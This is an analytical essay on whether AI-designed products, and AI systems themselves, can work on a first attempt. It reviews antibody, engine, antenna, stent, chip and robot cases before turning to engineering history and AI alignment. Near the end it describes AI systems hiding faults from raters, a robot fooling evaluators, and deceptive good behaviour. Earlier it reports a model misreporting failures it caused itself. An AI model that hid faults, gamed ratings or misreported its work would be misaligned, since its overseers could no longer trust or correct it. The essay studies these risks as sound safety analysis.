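The table counts only the designs that reached the laboratory. Latent Labs first checked its designs with other models that predict protein structures. In a separate benchmark, only about 1% of its antibody designs passed such checks on average, and some tasks needed around a thousand designs to get a good one. The few designs it tested in the laboratory were therefore selected from a much larger number generated on a computer.

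JAM-2's perfect score also depended heavily on the number of attempts. Nabla Bio picked 16 of Chai-2's targets and designed antibodies in two formats for each, a small single-chain one and a full-length one. Counting only the format closest to the one Chai-2 had used for each target, JAM-2 got hits for 11 targets and Chai-2 for 7. JAM-2's other five successes came from the other format.

The two models often failed on different targets. In the matching formats, JAM-2 succeeded on six targets where Chai-2 had failed, and failed on two where Chai-2 had succeeded. JAM-2 had more than twice as many attempts, which explains some of its lead but not its two failures. If every design from one model fails on a target, another model may still find that target fairly easy. Someone who could test only 40 designs might therefore do better with 20 from each model than with 40 from one.

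JAM-2's failures clustered too. It got no hits for four of the nine targets in the full-length comparison, even though its full-length antibodies had an average hit rate of 18%. At that rate, 45 independent designs would almost certainly have included a hit. In another experiment, Nabla Bio chose 20 binding sites on each of ten targets and tested about 600 designs for each site. Even on the five targets where JAM-2 did best, it got no hits at 30% to 70% of the sites. It did better at sites that repel water.

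If a company could make only one antibody, it would want the model to rank the best design first. JAM-2 ranks its designs, so Nabla Bio checked whether the 45 ranked highest for each of the ten targets had done better than the rest. They had a clearly higher hit rate for only four targets.

Whether a design counts as a hit also depends on the test. Every Chai-2 design in one format bound a protein called TNFL9, while JAM-2's designs in the same format all failed. Nabla Bio suggests that Chai-2's result was inflated because its developers used an artificially paired version of the protein, which may have given the antibodies more places to bind. Nabla Bio is a competitor and made all its measurements in its own laboratory, so an independent test of both models on the same samples would be much more convincing.

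### From binding to a medicine

An antibody medicine has to do more than bind its target, and even binding can be difficult. Many of the most valuable targets are receptors embedded in a cell's outer membrane, which are harder to bind than free-floating proteins. JAM-2 had hit rates of 11.7% on one such receptor, CXCR4, and 3.8% on another, CXCR7. At 3.8%, a batch of 20 designs would have about a 54% chance of including a hit, even if the designs succeeded independently.

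An antibody must also be easy to produce and must not clump together or stick to the wrong things. More than half of the JAM-2 designs that Nabla Bio examined passed its basic checks for these properties. Latent Labs used slightly different checks, and 47% of its hits passed all four. If 18% of designs bind and half of those pass, about 9% do both.

The immune system might also attack the medicine. Latent Labs exposed immune cells from ten healthy donors to four of its antibodies and saw no reaction. As far as the company knows, this was the first such test of an antibody designed from scratch by AI. The result is encouraging, but ten donors are too few to rule out a fairly common problem. If a quarter of people would react, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the ten donors would.

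A medicine must then have a useful effect in the body. Origin-1's developers produced an antibody that blocked its target, but only after a further round of AI-guided improvement. Latent Labs says that its antibodies still need animal studies and clinical trials, and that most candidate medicines fail in trials. A design that fails in the laboratory wastes a little protein and a few weeks. The first dose in a person could do far more harm, and none of these four sets of tests included one.

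### Rocket engines that worked the first time

The best examples of AI-designed machines that have been built and run are rocket engines. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, developed Noyron, a program that turns performance requirements into designs ready for 3D printing. In June 2024, the company tested a small copper engine at a site in England. According to *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*, the engine completed every test on the first try, including a short run and then a longer one. Airborne Engineering, which operates the site, confirms in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024) that the engine produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne, and completed a long burn.

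LEAP 71 later fired an aerospike, an uncommon type of engine in which the exhaust flows around a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. The spike is very hard to cool because gas at 3,500°C surrounds it. This engine also worked on the first attempt, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP71 successfully hot fire tests aerospike engine* and Fraunhofer ILT, the research institute that heat-treated it. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the company has since taken two engines four times as powerful from specifications to ignition in under three weeks.

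These were physical tests of complicated machines, and the aerospike was a fairly unusual design. But people contributed more than "designed by AI" suggests. The University of Sheffield says that Noyron designed the first engine without human intervention, but also that its own rocket team's guidance "ensured that the engine design worked first-time". LEAP 71's chief executive, Josefine Lissner, said that the company had extended Noyron's physics to deal with the aerospike, a new type of engine for the system (3D ADEPT Media's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests 3D printed aerospike engine*).

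Noyron also seems to work differently from a language model or a surrogate model trained on old designs. 3D Printing Industry describes it as having physics-based reasoning built in. Its success is therefore better evidence for the value of writing down good engineering knowledge than for the abilities of models that learn from data.

Two successes are also too few to establish a high success rate. A designer with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would get two in a row a quarter of the time, and companies are more likely to publicise a success than a failure. A firing on a test stand also isn't a full first attempt, because the engine didn't have to lift a rocket or survive a flight. If it had exploded, LEAP 71 would have lost the engine and perhaps damaged the stand, but it could have printed another engine.

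### An antenna that nobody had built

Language models can now do much of the ordinary design work in electronics, but published examples often stop before anyone makes the product. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a specification for a satellite-navigation antenna on a circuit board. In about two hours, the model chose the materials, designed the antenna and its amplifier, laid out the board and prepared the manufacturing files. The design met every requirement in simulation, but nobody had made the prototype when the paper came out, so it was not yet known whether the first board would meet the specification.

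The simulations revealed several mistakes. Claude first tried a cheap, common board material, on which the antenna would have radiated only 28% of its power, and switched to one that raised this to 78%. It then couldn't get a measure of signal quality below the limit of 3 decibels by changing one dimension at a time, but changing two together lowered it to 2.46.

Claude also noticed in a data sheet that its transistor could not withstand the planned voltage, and redesigned that part of the circuit without being asked. But it missed some differences between the simulated circuit and the board. For example, four lines met at one junction in the simulation, but only three met there on the board, in a T shape. An engineer found this by looking at the layout. If nobody had checked, Claude would have sent the factory a board that didn't match its simulation.

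The antenna was not very novel, because it used a standard shape and the engineers had specified a transistor they already knew. A faulty board would also be cheap to replace. The experiment is good evidence that AI can save engineers a lot of time, but it was not meant to test whether AI can invent a new kind of antenna.

### A stent and a chip in simulation

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), the AI had to predict how each of its designs would perform before seeing the simulated result. GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that surgeons expand inside a narrowed blood vessel to hold it open. Expanding the stent strains the bends in its mesh, where the metal can crack. The model could change about 1,650 dimensions and run 15 simulations, one of which it used on the original stent.

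The model's first three designs were based on quite different ideas. One reduced the strain by 24% and met the requirements. Another reduced it by 15% but left the opening too narrow, and the third increased the strain. After 14 designs, the model had reduced the strain by 32%. An established optimisation program reduced it by only 10% from the same starting point.

At first, the model's strain predictions were wrong by two to five times the variation between computer rebuilds of the same design. From the fourth round of designs, its errors were smaller than that variation. It had learned from the earlier results, but the last designs were also easier to predict because they changed very little. Twelve of its 14 predictions were too optimistic, which is the bias to expect when a designer picks the ideas that look best (the optimizer's curse).

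The researchers had used a simplified simulation to save time. It left out crimping, the step in which a surgeon squeezes the stent onto a balloon before putting it into the patient. A design from an earlier run had reduced the strain by 25%, but when they tested it in a fuller simulation that included crimping, the reduction was only 14%. The worst-damaged spot had 63% less damage than in the original stent. But the new stent needed 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring parts of its mesh touched each other, two problems the model could not have learned about from the simplified simulation.

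Nobody built the redesigned stents, and even the fuller simulation did not include the blood vessel. The new stents had the same basic layout as the original but different proportions. A failed simulation used about two hours of computing, while a stent that broke in a patient could be fatal.

*Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026) reports a similar experiment with an AI chip. Claude Opus 4.8 adjusted 15 features of the chip and ran each version in a simulator. Its best design was 5.4% faster than a simulated H200, a leading commercial chip, on nine calculations. The result is modest because the H200 has to do many other things well, and nobody manufactured the new design.

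Working alone, the model used about 70% fewer simulations when it knew what the 15 features represented. In some runs, Sharan and colleagues hid this information and gave the model only anonymous numbers. It then used an average of 194 simulations, compared with 58 when it knew the features' names, and got worse results.

But 58 simulations is still a lot, and the model needed them. In one run, it treated most of the chip's fast memory as unnecessary and removed it to make room for more processors. Simulation showed that this made the chip slower on some calculations, and the model corrected the mistake in the next round. In a manufactured chip, that mistake would have required a respin.

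### What one round of feedback adds

*Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on *Phoenix-bench*, a set of 511 real faults in the code that engineers use to describe chips and other digital hardware. The researchers asked the agents to fix each fault and ran the repaired designs in a simulator. A repair had to fix the fault without breaking anything that had worked before.

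| Agent | Fixed without feedback | Fixed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 38.6% | 84.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 75.9% |

The agents got only one chance to correct their work, so the improvement didn't come from trying over and over. If Claude Code had made two independent attempts, each with a 38.6% success rate, it would have fixed 62% of the faults at least once. The other 22 percentage points of its final success rate came from learning what had gone wrong.

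However, the feedback was unusually helpful because the simulator's error log could show the faulty line and the value the test expected. When a real chip fails in a customer's computer, engineers have far vaguer clues and may spend weeks finding the cause. AI would probably learn less from one physical failure than these results suggest.

Other information helped much less. When Zou and colleagues told Claude Code which files to change, it fixed 120 faults it had failed to fix before, but failed to fix 113 that it had fixed before. It seems to have treated the list as an instruction to edit every file. The agents also did worse on complicated repairs. Claude Code fixed 54% of the simplest faults but only 30% of those that required many changes or changes to several files.

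These were repairs to existing designs, so they tested the agents' ability to understand someone else's work more than to invent. The models are also no longer the best available. Newer ones may do better on the first attempt and so gain less from feedback.

### Fighting robots designed in one go

In *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), each model designed a robot's body and wrote the program that controlled it. The robots fought in a physics simulator, each trying to push its opponent off a raised platform. To qualify, a robot first had to win or draw a best-of-three match against a 342-kilogram plastic block that couldn't move by itself.

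In one experiment, 21 models each designed 250 robots without any feedback. Of the 5,250 designs, 4,384 could be built in the simulator and 2,242 qualified, or 43% of the total. The share that qualified was 91% for Claude Fable 5, 71% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for two versions of Grok.

Gemini 3.1 Pro designed the robot that won the tournament between the models, but only 40% of its designs qualified. Someone who could make 250 robots and keep the best might choose Gemini, but Claude would be much safer for a single attempt.

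Some of the models' designs accounted for problems before any test had revealed them. In a separate set of robots designed without feedback, 96 had wheels tall enough to drive upside down and programs that could detect when the robot had flipped and reverse its steering. Human engineers often learn about this kind of problem only after a machine has fallen over.

Feedback still helped most models. GPT-6 Astra's best robot had a rating of 1,352 without feedback and 1,539 with it. On the usual scale for such ratings, the robot made with feedback would be expected to win about three quarters of its matches against the other. Even the robot made without feedback was the best of 30 designs, so it wasn't really a single attempt. Another model, Kimi K3, made five four-wheeled robots that won two of their 15 qualifying matches. It then changed the body and the program, and the new robot won all three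 of its qualifying matches.

Most models produced worse robots when they could write their own tests and build practice opponents than when the researchers gave them match results in a fixed format. Some of the models' tests poorly predicted how the robots would do in the real tournament.

The robots were often quite original, with scoops, spinning drums and movable weights. But losing a match had no consequences, and beating a block of plastic is a low standard. Tiwary and colleagues warn that a robot that works in their simulator may not work in reality.

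### Stopping at the first attempt

An AI may not test its work even when it could do so easily. Epoch AI, a research group, found this when it gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the standards on average in the first round of results. If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected each piece or sent it back for revision.

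An AI can misread the results of its own trial. GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output too strictly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, although its own limit had caused them. An AI that made the same mistake when testing a prototype might redesign a part that already worked.

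The second round covered newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important results.

Accepting the first calculation is a worrying habit in a designer that gets only one real attempt. In the ball-and-cup exercise, people who succeeded took careful measurements before their one full run. An AI with this habit might skip those measurements even when they would take almost no effort. The researchers in the stent study avoided this problem by giving the model a fixed number of simulations and returning detailed results after each round.

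Epoch's tasks were real but fairly ordinary, and a failure mostly wasted the time of whoever had to correct it. The scores also exclude a simple chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

### New designs and high stakes

None of these cases combined a radically new design with a first test in which failure would have been disastrous.

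| Design | How new it was | First test | Designs tried | Cost of a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | New loops on familiar antibody structures | Physical, in a laboratory | 4 to about 12,000 per target | Some protein and a few weeks |
| Rocket engines | One conventional, one uncommon type | Physical, on the ground | 1 of each reported | An engine and time at a test site |
| Antenna | Standard type | Simulated | 1, refined through many simulations | Computing time |
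| Stent | New proportions, same layout | Simulated | 14 | About two hours of computing |
| AI chip | New settings for a familiar type of chip | Simulated | Average of 58 to 194 per run | Computing time |
| Hardware repairs | Corrections to existing designs | Simulated | 1, then 1 correction | Computing time |
| Fighting robots | Often original, within fixed rules | Simulated | 250 per model | Computing time |

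The antibodies and the stent could involve high stakes only once someone puts them into a patient. By then, they would have gone through many more tests, and people would probably have changed the designs. The aerospike comes closest to being a new design whose physical failure would be costly, but a small engine on a test stand is still easy to replace.

As with new chips, low stakes may make first attempts look less reliable than they could be. A company that could make only one antibody might run more simulations, combine several models and choose an easier binding site, and so beat Chai-2's 16%. But extra checking would help only if it separated good designs from bad ones, and JAM-2's ranking clearly did that for only four of ten targets.

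## How margins, part-by-part tests, simulation and proof replace trials

Some radically new machines have worked the first time because their builders found the serious faults beforehand. One example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which was too big to fit inside a rocket, so NASA launched it folded up in December 2021. It unfolded on the way to an orbit about a million miles from Earth, and nobody could have reached it to free a stuck part.

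### A telescope tested in two halves

In *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, Kalia, Evans and colleagues count 344 single points of failure, parts with no backup whose failure would probably have ruined the telescope. These involved 178 release devices, which held things in place during launch and then had to let go. The sunshield, five thin sheets the size of a tennis court, needed 107 of them. In each, an electric current broke a fuse wire, which freed a nut and let a spring push a pin out of the folded sheets.

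The supplier had claimed a very high reliability for these devices without using any test data. Kalia and colleagues estimated that each device was 99.94% to 99.96% reliable. If the devices were independent, the chance that all 178 would work was only 90% to 93%. To raise that chance to 99%, each device could fail only about once in 18,000 uses. The estimate was deliberately pessimistic, and one successful launch can't show how far it was from the true reliability.

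NASA could not test the whole telescope under realistic conditions because no vacuum chamber could reproduce both the heat on one side of the sunshield and the extreme cold on the other. NASA's *Stress Tests* explains that engineers tested the telescope in two halves and relied on software to predict how the halves would work together. The half with the mirrors and instruments spent 100 days in a cold chamber in Houston. The team had already rehearsed the procedure with spare mirrors so that a mistake would not damage the real ones.

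*The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (2023) calls this approach "piecewise verification by analysis". Engineers ran tests to check parts of a computer model, then used the complete model to predict what nobody could measure on Earth. They added allowances for errors in the model, and a separate group repeated the most important analyses with its own software. In flight, some allowances were about the right size and others were larger than necessary.

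Controllers could also correct the telescope's alignment after launch. Its main mirror has 18 segments, which must line up to within tens of nanometres. That is far more precise than anyone could guarantee after a rocket launch, so the designers allowed for initial errors of up to a millimetre and gave each segment motors to remove them. The largest sideways correction used 68% of the motors' range, and the largest correction in or out used 9%. Controllers began cautiously with a single motor step on one segment, then tried slightly larger moves before starting on most of the others.

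The James Webb Space Telescope worked the first time partly because its parts had failed on the ground. Dozens of sunshield screws came loose in a vibration test, and engineers damaged some valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent. Human errors like these added $600 million and 18 months to the project. A release device failed during testing in 2019, and its maker had to redesign it. According to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope*, a report by the US government's auditors, the project's cost nearly doubled to $9.7 billion and its launch slipped by more than seven years from the 2009 plan.

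Some surprises remained even after all this testing. The telescope's temperature-related movements were sometimes much smaller than the models had predicted, and nobody knew why. That error was harmless, but an equally large one in the other direction might not have been. In May 2022, a tiny meteoroid distorted one mirror segment more than expected. About ten similar hits could use up the telescope's allowance for optical errors, but that margin gave NASA time to respond, and it planned to point the telescope away from its direction of travel where possible.

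### A reactor built one layer at a time

In 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a city by stacking graphite blocks containing lumps of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, but some neutrons escape through the surface of the pile. A larger pile loses a smaller share of them, so at a certain size, the critical size, the reaction keeps itself going.

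*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team could tell when the pile was approaching that size. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity, A. If each generation of neutrons could only just replace itself in an infinitely large pile, A would grow in proportion to R², where R is the pile's effective radius, and R²/A would stay constant. In a pile that could sustain a reaction, A would grow faster, so R²/A would fall, reaching zero at the critical size.

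The last column of the table shows where a straight line through each measurement and the one in the row above would reach zero.

| Layers built | Activity, A | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The pile became critical at about layer 56. Fermi drew a curve through the points, which is more accurate than the straight lines, but the straight lines would also have been safe. They predict the critical layer too early, so anyone relying on them would have taken precautions too soon.

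Well before that layer, the team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and took them out only once a day for measurements. Any one strip was enough to stop the reaction. They ended construction at layer 57, so that even with all the cadmium removed, each generation of neutrons was only about 0.06% larger than the last. A small share of the neutrons appear after a delay, which slows the reaction's growth. At its fastest, the reaction doubled in intensity about once a minute, so people had time to respond.

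On 2 December, Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod in steps. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, Fermi correctly predicted where the neutron count would level off after each step. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, recounts that an automatic safety rod once slammed into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low. That afternoon, the reaction sustained itself, and the team let it reach only about half a watt before stopping it with the safety rods. Ten days later, they ran it at 200 watts.

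This was the team's 31st experimental pile, according to Argonne National Laboratory. The calculations relied on measurements from earlier piles, which had slightly underestimated how well the materials would work. In case the materials worked less well than expected, the builders had surrounded the pile with an airtight tent so they could pump out the air, which absorbs some neutrons.

Fermi's method worked because the neutron count rose smoothly and the same physics governed the pile before and after it became critical. If the count had hardly changed until layer 56 and then shot up, building slowly would have given no warning. The method would also have been much less safe if the reaction had grown faster than the rods could fall.

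### Robots that practise in simulation

A robot can practise thousands of times in a simulator without breaking anything, but it may learn to rely on something the simulator gets wrong. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this risk with a robot arm for open surgery, in which the surgeon holds a wound open with a metal retractor and then hands the retractor to an assistant. They trained the arm to take the assistant's place, using 1,500 simulated demonstrations and no real ones.

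Two surgeons then offered the real robot a retractor 50 times over a model abdomen, and the robot had one try each time. It grasped the retractor in 45 trials and kept the wound properly open in 39. The team also trained seven versions that each lacked one feature of the full system or had only half the training data. The table shows four of them.

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped by the real robot | Wound kept open by the real robot |
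|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No blanked-out camera images in training | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No masking of the background | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| No smoothing of movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No practice at recovering from errors | 80% | 78% | 34% |

Masking blacks out everything in the camera image except the retractor, a metal tool. The version without masking did third best of the eight in simulation but worst on the real robot. A simulated room never looks quite like a real one, so the robot did much better when it couldn't see the room. With masking, the simulator only had to be accurate about the retractor and how to grip it.

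Wang and colleagues needed a real robot to learn how much masking mattered, because they could not have learned it from the simulated scores alone. The full system also did worse with a retractor it had not trained on, which had a round handle instead of a flat one. The system grasped this retractor 58% of the time and kept the wound open 50% of the time.

Simulators can be better at comparing designs than at predicting how well they will work. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five control systems on a cheap robot arm and on a detailed digital copy of it. None had trained on data from the real arm. The digital copy ranked all five in the correct order, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck. But it overestimated every system's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The ranking might be enough to choose a system when the stakes are low, but for a critical attempt, people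 also need to know whether the best system is good enough.

Other results vary widely. Hickok cites a 79.2% success rate at picking up and placing real objects for *MolmoB0T* (2026), which also trained robots only in simulation. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best system succeeded in only 25% of real trials, with rates ranging from 40% for putting a banana on a plate to 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. *Agentic RSR* (2026) let an AI agent revise its plans in simulation before using a real robot. The agent completed 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also worked in reality.

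### A margin that belonged to another rocket

An Ariane 5 launched the Webb telescope. The first Ariane 5, launched on 4 June 1996, lasted about 40 seconds. Its guidance software was almost the same as Ariane 4's, which had worked well for years. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains what went wrong.

One calculation in the software was useful only before lift-off. It kept running for the first 40 seconds of flight because, on Ariane 4, this made it easier to restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. The software converted the result, a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed, to a format that could not hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the guidance unit shut itself down.

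The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and broke up. If two units each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, both will fail on only one flight in a million, but a design fault they share removes that protection.

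The engineers had considered this kind of error. They identified seven numbers that might grow too large and added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep a fifth of the computer's capacity free and partly because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those numbers within range. That margin had been enough for Ariane 4, but nobody seems to have checked it against Ariane 5's flight path.

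A fairly simple simulation would have revealed the fault. The inquiry found that engineers could have fed the guidance unit the signals it would receive on an Ariane 5 flight. But the companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and they used software models instead of the real units when simulating whole flights. The Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had shown the unit was suitable. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible.

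### What a proof checker guarantees

Tests and simulations cover only the cases someone tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and rejects it if any step does not follow from the axioms or earlier steps.

AI systems now find important proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The proof shows that, on all but a small fraction of inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its AI system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean accepted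 the proof, and the system then improved the result twice.

Two mathematicians announced an earlier proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2019, but withdrew it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step (Aaronson, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*). Lean would reject a proof with a gap like that. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he believed the new proof before he understood it, because Lean had checked it and human experts had read it.

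If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem, exactly as written in Lean, follows from the axioms, provided that Lean has no relevant bug. It doesn't matter how the AI found the proof or how reliable the AI usually is. But Lean can't check whether the theorem means what people think it means. The new result rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson had already conjectured didn't exist, and it has no effect on quantum computers' ability to factor large numbers. Yet one computer scientist announced online that it had killed "the dream of quantum supremacy".

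People therefore still have to read a theorem's statement carefully, even when they can't read its proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, 40 hours a week, would take more than two years. Lean's public leaderboard divides the work similarly, with careful review of each new problem and automatic checks of the solutions.

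### Unlimited attempts

If a reliable checker tests every proof an AI writes, the first proof anyone uses will be correct even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, because the checker rejects the wrong ones. The AI's success rate affects only how long the search takes.

Checking a proof also takes little time or computing power. AI CERTs, a training company's website, reports that an AI system from the company Harmonic took about six hours on eight powerful chips to find one proof, which Lean then checked in about a minute on a laptop.

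An ordinary test doesn't work as well, because it occasionally passes a bad design. Suppose one design in a million is sound, and a test passes every sound design but also one flawed design in 10,000. An AI could keep generating designs until one passed, but that design would have only about a 1% chance of being sound. Trying more designs wouldn't help, because more flawed designs would pass along with the sound ones. The designer would need a stricter test or a better way of generating designs.

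### What a proof about a machine leaves out

Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, a proof about a machine needs a specification, which states exactly what the machine must do, and a model of the machine and its surroundings. Either can be wrong. For example, to prove that Ariane 5's guidance software would never produce too large a number, engineers would have had to state how fast the rocket could move sideways. If they had used figures from its predecessor, Ariane 4, a checker could have accepted the proof, and the rocket would still have failed.

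A proof can therefore make a machine look much safer than it is. If a proof shows that the chance of disaster is below one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the model it relies on omits something important, the true chance could be as high as about 2%. A stricter proof would hardly change that, so the engineers would do better to spend their time testing the model.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying these methods to AI itself. Their co-authors include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. A "guaranteed safe" AI system would have three parts:

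- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which says which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee could be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory eventually reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory can make new designs much safer, but weaker evidence that it can do so before anything has failed, since engineers had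 plenty of collapsed bridges to learn from.

One difficulty is writing the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues would like to require that an AI never take an action that might plausibly cause someone harm, but they admit that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define mathematically. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of possible ones. That would reduce the damage from one bad definition, but it wouldn't help if all the definitions missed the same kind of harm.

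The world model may be even harder, because it has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. For a general AI system, that could include how millions of people respond to its advice. Dalrymple and colleagues propose being cautious where possible, so that the model allows for more outcomes than could really happen. This works well for a bridge, because engineers can assume a heavier load than any it will carry. But a model that allowed for every possible human reaction might rule out the AI saying anything. A less cautious model would allow the AI to be useful, but people would have to trust the model's assumptions about how others behave.

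Proof is much more promising for ordinary software, where the rules are clear and the program's surroundings are simpler. AI CERTs reports that Harmonic's system succeeded on 183 of the 189 specifications in VERINA, a benchmark for producing verified code. The six failures are less worrying than a 3% error rate in normal software, because programmers know not to rely on code that lacks a valid proof. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply a similar idea to the software through which an AI agent acts. They prove that this software enforces certain limits whatever action the AI requests, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of event included in their model.

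### Which tasks suit a single attempt

These projects are famous partly because they succeeded, so they don't show how often the methods work. The Mars Observer also had careful engineers and extensive tests, but it failed. Still, comparing the successes with the failures suggests which properties of a task make it plausible to succeed the first time.

| Property of the task | Where it helped | Where it was missing |
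|---|---|---|
| People can test the uncertain parts under realistic conditions | The Webb telescope's release devices | Mars Observer's eleven months in space |
| Danger gives a clear warning and develops slowly | Chicago Pile-1's neutron counts | Ariane 5, which flew normally for 36 seconds |
| The design can correct errors after it starts | The Webb telescope's movable mirrors | Ariane 5's guidance units, which could not restart in flight |
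| The model is accurate about everything that affects the result | The surgical robot with masking | The same robot without masking |
| People can state exactly what counts as success, and check it | The Aaronson-Ambainis proof | A general definition of "harm" |

A task doesn't need all five properties. Fermi had no proof that the pile was safe, but he could watch it approach the danger point and stop it. A mathematician doesn't need a warning before a proof fails, because a failed proof harms nobody. But if a task had none of these properties, the designer would have to predict everything correctly, which none of these successes required.

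Designers can sometimes choose a design with more of these properties. The *Origins Space Telescope Mission Concept Study Report* (2019) describes a proposed telescope on which only a solar array, a sunshield and a cover would have to unfold or open in space. It would have no credible single point of failure, and engineers could test the entire observatory in a vacuum before launch. An AI designer could search far more designs than people can to find ones this easy to test. But its goal would need to include testability, because a search for the best predicted performance could easily lead to another telescope with 344 single points of failure.

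## Whether lessons from harmless failures apply to dangerous systems

NASA could test the Webb telescope in two halves because its parts behave much the same in a cold chamber as in space. AI developers similarly find and fix faults in systems too weak to do great harm, and hope the fixes will hold in later systems that could. Yudkowsky and his critics agree that some lessons will carry over, but disagree about how many will and how many would be needed to get a dangerous system right on the first attempt.

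Suppose that, without lessons from weaker systems, the first AI able to overpower humanity would have an average of m faults that would lead it to try. Let T be the share of these faults that developers remove using those lessons. If the faults are independent, the chance that none remains is e^(−m(1−T)).

| Average number of fatal faults without any lessons, m | T = 50% | T = 90% | T = 99% | T = 99.9% |
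|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 61% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 37% | 90% | 99% |

Nobody has measured m or T for such a system. Yudkowsky's guess that about half of the problems will first appear in systems that may already be hiding things suggests a T of around 50%. Success would then be very unlikely with an average of ten faults to remove, but would have a 61% chance with an average of one. Real faults probably share causes, which would make a faultless system somewhat more likely than the table suggests for the same average number of faults.

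### How testing and fixing can fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, who ran the ball-and-cup exercise, describes several ways T could be low. He reasons that humanity will probably survive if people can see an AI's problems and keep fixing them, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where people can't. Two of these cases are familiar, a sudden jump in ability and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive, but the others require neither.

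The process meant to remove problems can hide them instead. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can earn the money by making the software fail silently, so the executive sees fewer problems but customers have as many as before. He thinks training an AI on people's ratings has the same effect, because a hidden fault gets the same rating as a corrected one. In 2017, OpenAI used ratings to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people rating it.

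Training can hide some problems while fixing many others. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which people can see 80. If training removes 90% of the visible faults but only 10% of the hidden ones, 26 remain, and 18 of those are hidden. The model is much better than before, but people would get no warning of most of its remaining faults.

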